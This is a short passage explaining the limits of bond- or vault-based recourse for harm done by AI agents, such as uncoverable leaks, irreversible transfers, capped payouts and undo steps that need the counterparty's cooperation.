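Recourse covers only harm that the parties can limit and measure before the agent acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude stolen or leaked data, irreversible transfers, damage to reputation, physical effects, and knock-on losses with no upper limit. A payout cap in the contract doesn't make these harms eligible, because a $1,000 cap on a leak limits the customer's compensation but not the harm the leak causes.

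Even for covered harm, the payment stops at the cap. If a supplier keeps a buyer's deposit and the buyer loses a $20,000 contract because it could not afford to reorder, a $5,000 bond covers the deposit at most. The vault also protects only the money inside it. It cannot verify that a receipt is true or make a provider supply one.

Some undo steps also need the counterparty to do something other than pay. A supplier might have to return an original document, release an export licence or stop using a drawing. A large enough bond gives it a reason to comply, but if it still refuses, the buyer receives money and the undo step doesn't happen.
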